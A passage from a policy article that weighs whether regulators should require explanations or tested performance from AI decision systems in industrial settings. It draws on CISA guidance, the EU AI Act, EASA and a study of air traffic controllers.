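The voluntary CISA guidance encourages operators to request clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its decisions, but it calls the adequacy of explainable AI for industrial settings an "open question". It also recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as readings from separate vibration or temperature sensors. For example, a fitter with a handheld vibration meter can find a loose sensor that the explanation would not reveal. US grid and nuclear operators should also check their regulators' current requirements.

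### Explanations or tested performance

Regulators could require automated systems to explain their decisions, or require proof of good performance and leave explanations optional. The AI Act calls for transparency because some systems are opaque and complex, and deployers need to understand them to meet their own obligations (*Recital 72*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). CISA says that when people can't tell how a model decides, they have trouble diagnosing its errors and auditing it.

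Performance figures are also averages, so a planner who knows that a tool is right 95% of the time still can't tell whether today's alarm is one of the errors. The planner might be able to tell from an explanation, as in the earlier example of the out-of-date service record.

The argument for tested performance is that a plausible but false reason can easily satisfy a duty to explain. Explanations also don't reliably improve understanding. Fennedy and colleagues cite a study by Pushparaj and colleagues that found explanations affected air traffic controllers' brain activity and trust, but found no evidence that they made the system's advice easier to understand.

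Outcomes are easier to verify than explanations. CISA works through a fictional case in which AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Success means 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness, all of which the operator can measure without reading an explanation. EASA also puts performance first, describing explainability as "impractical" unless there is confidence that the system behaves as intended.

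Performance tests cover only the conditions in the test data. CISA warns that models can lose accuracy as production processes change. An explanation might alert an operator to such a change, but only if it identifies the inputs that drove the decision.

It would make sense to require performance tests for every decision model. It would also make sense to require evidence of faithfulness and a reader trial for any explanation that operators use to accept or override the model's advice. Requiring explanations without that evidence could leave operators worse at spotting errors than if they had no explanation. Investigators, however, can change a reading and rerun the decision without an explanation, as long as they have the saved input, the exact decision model and its settings.
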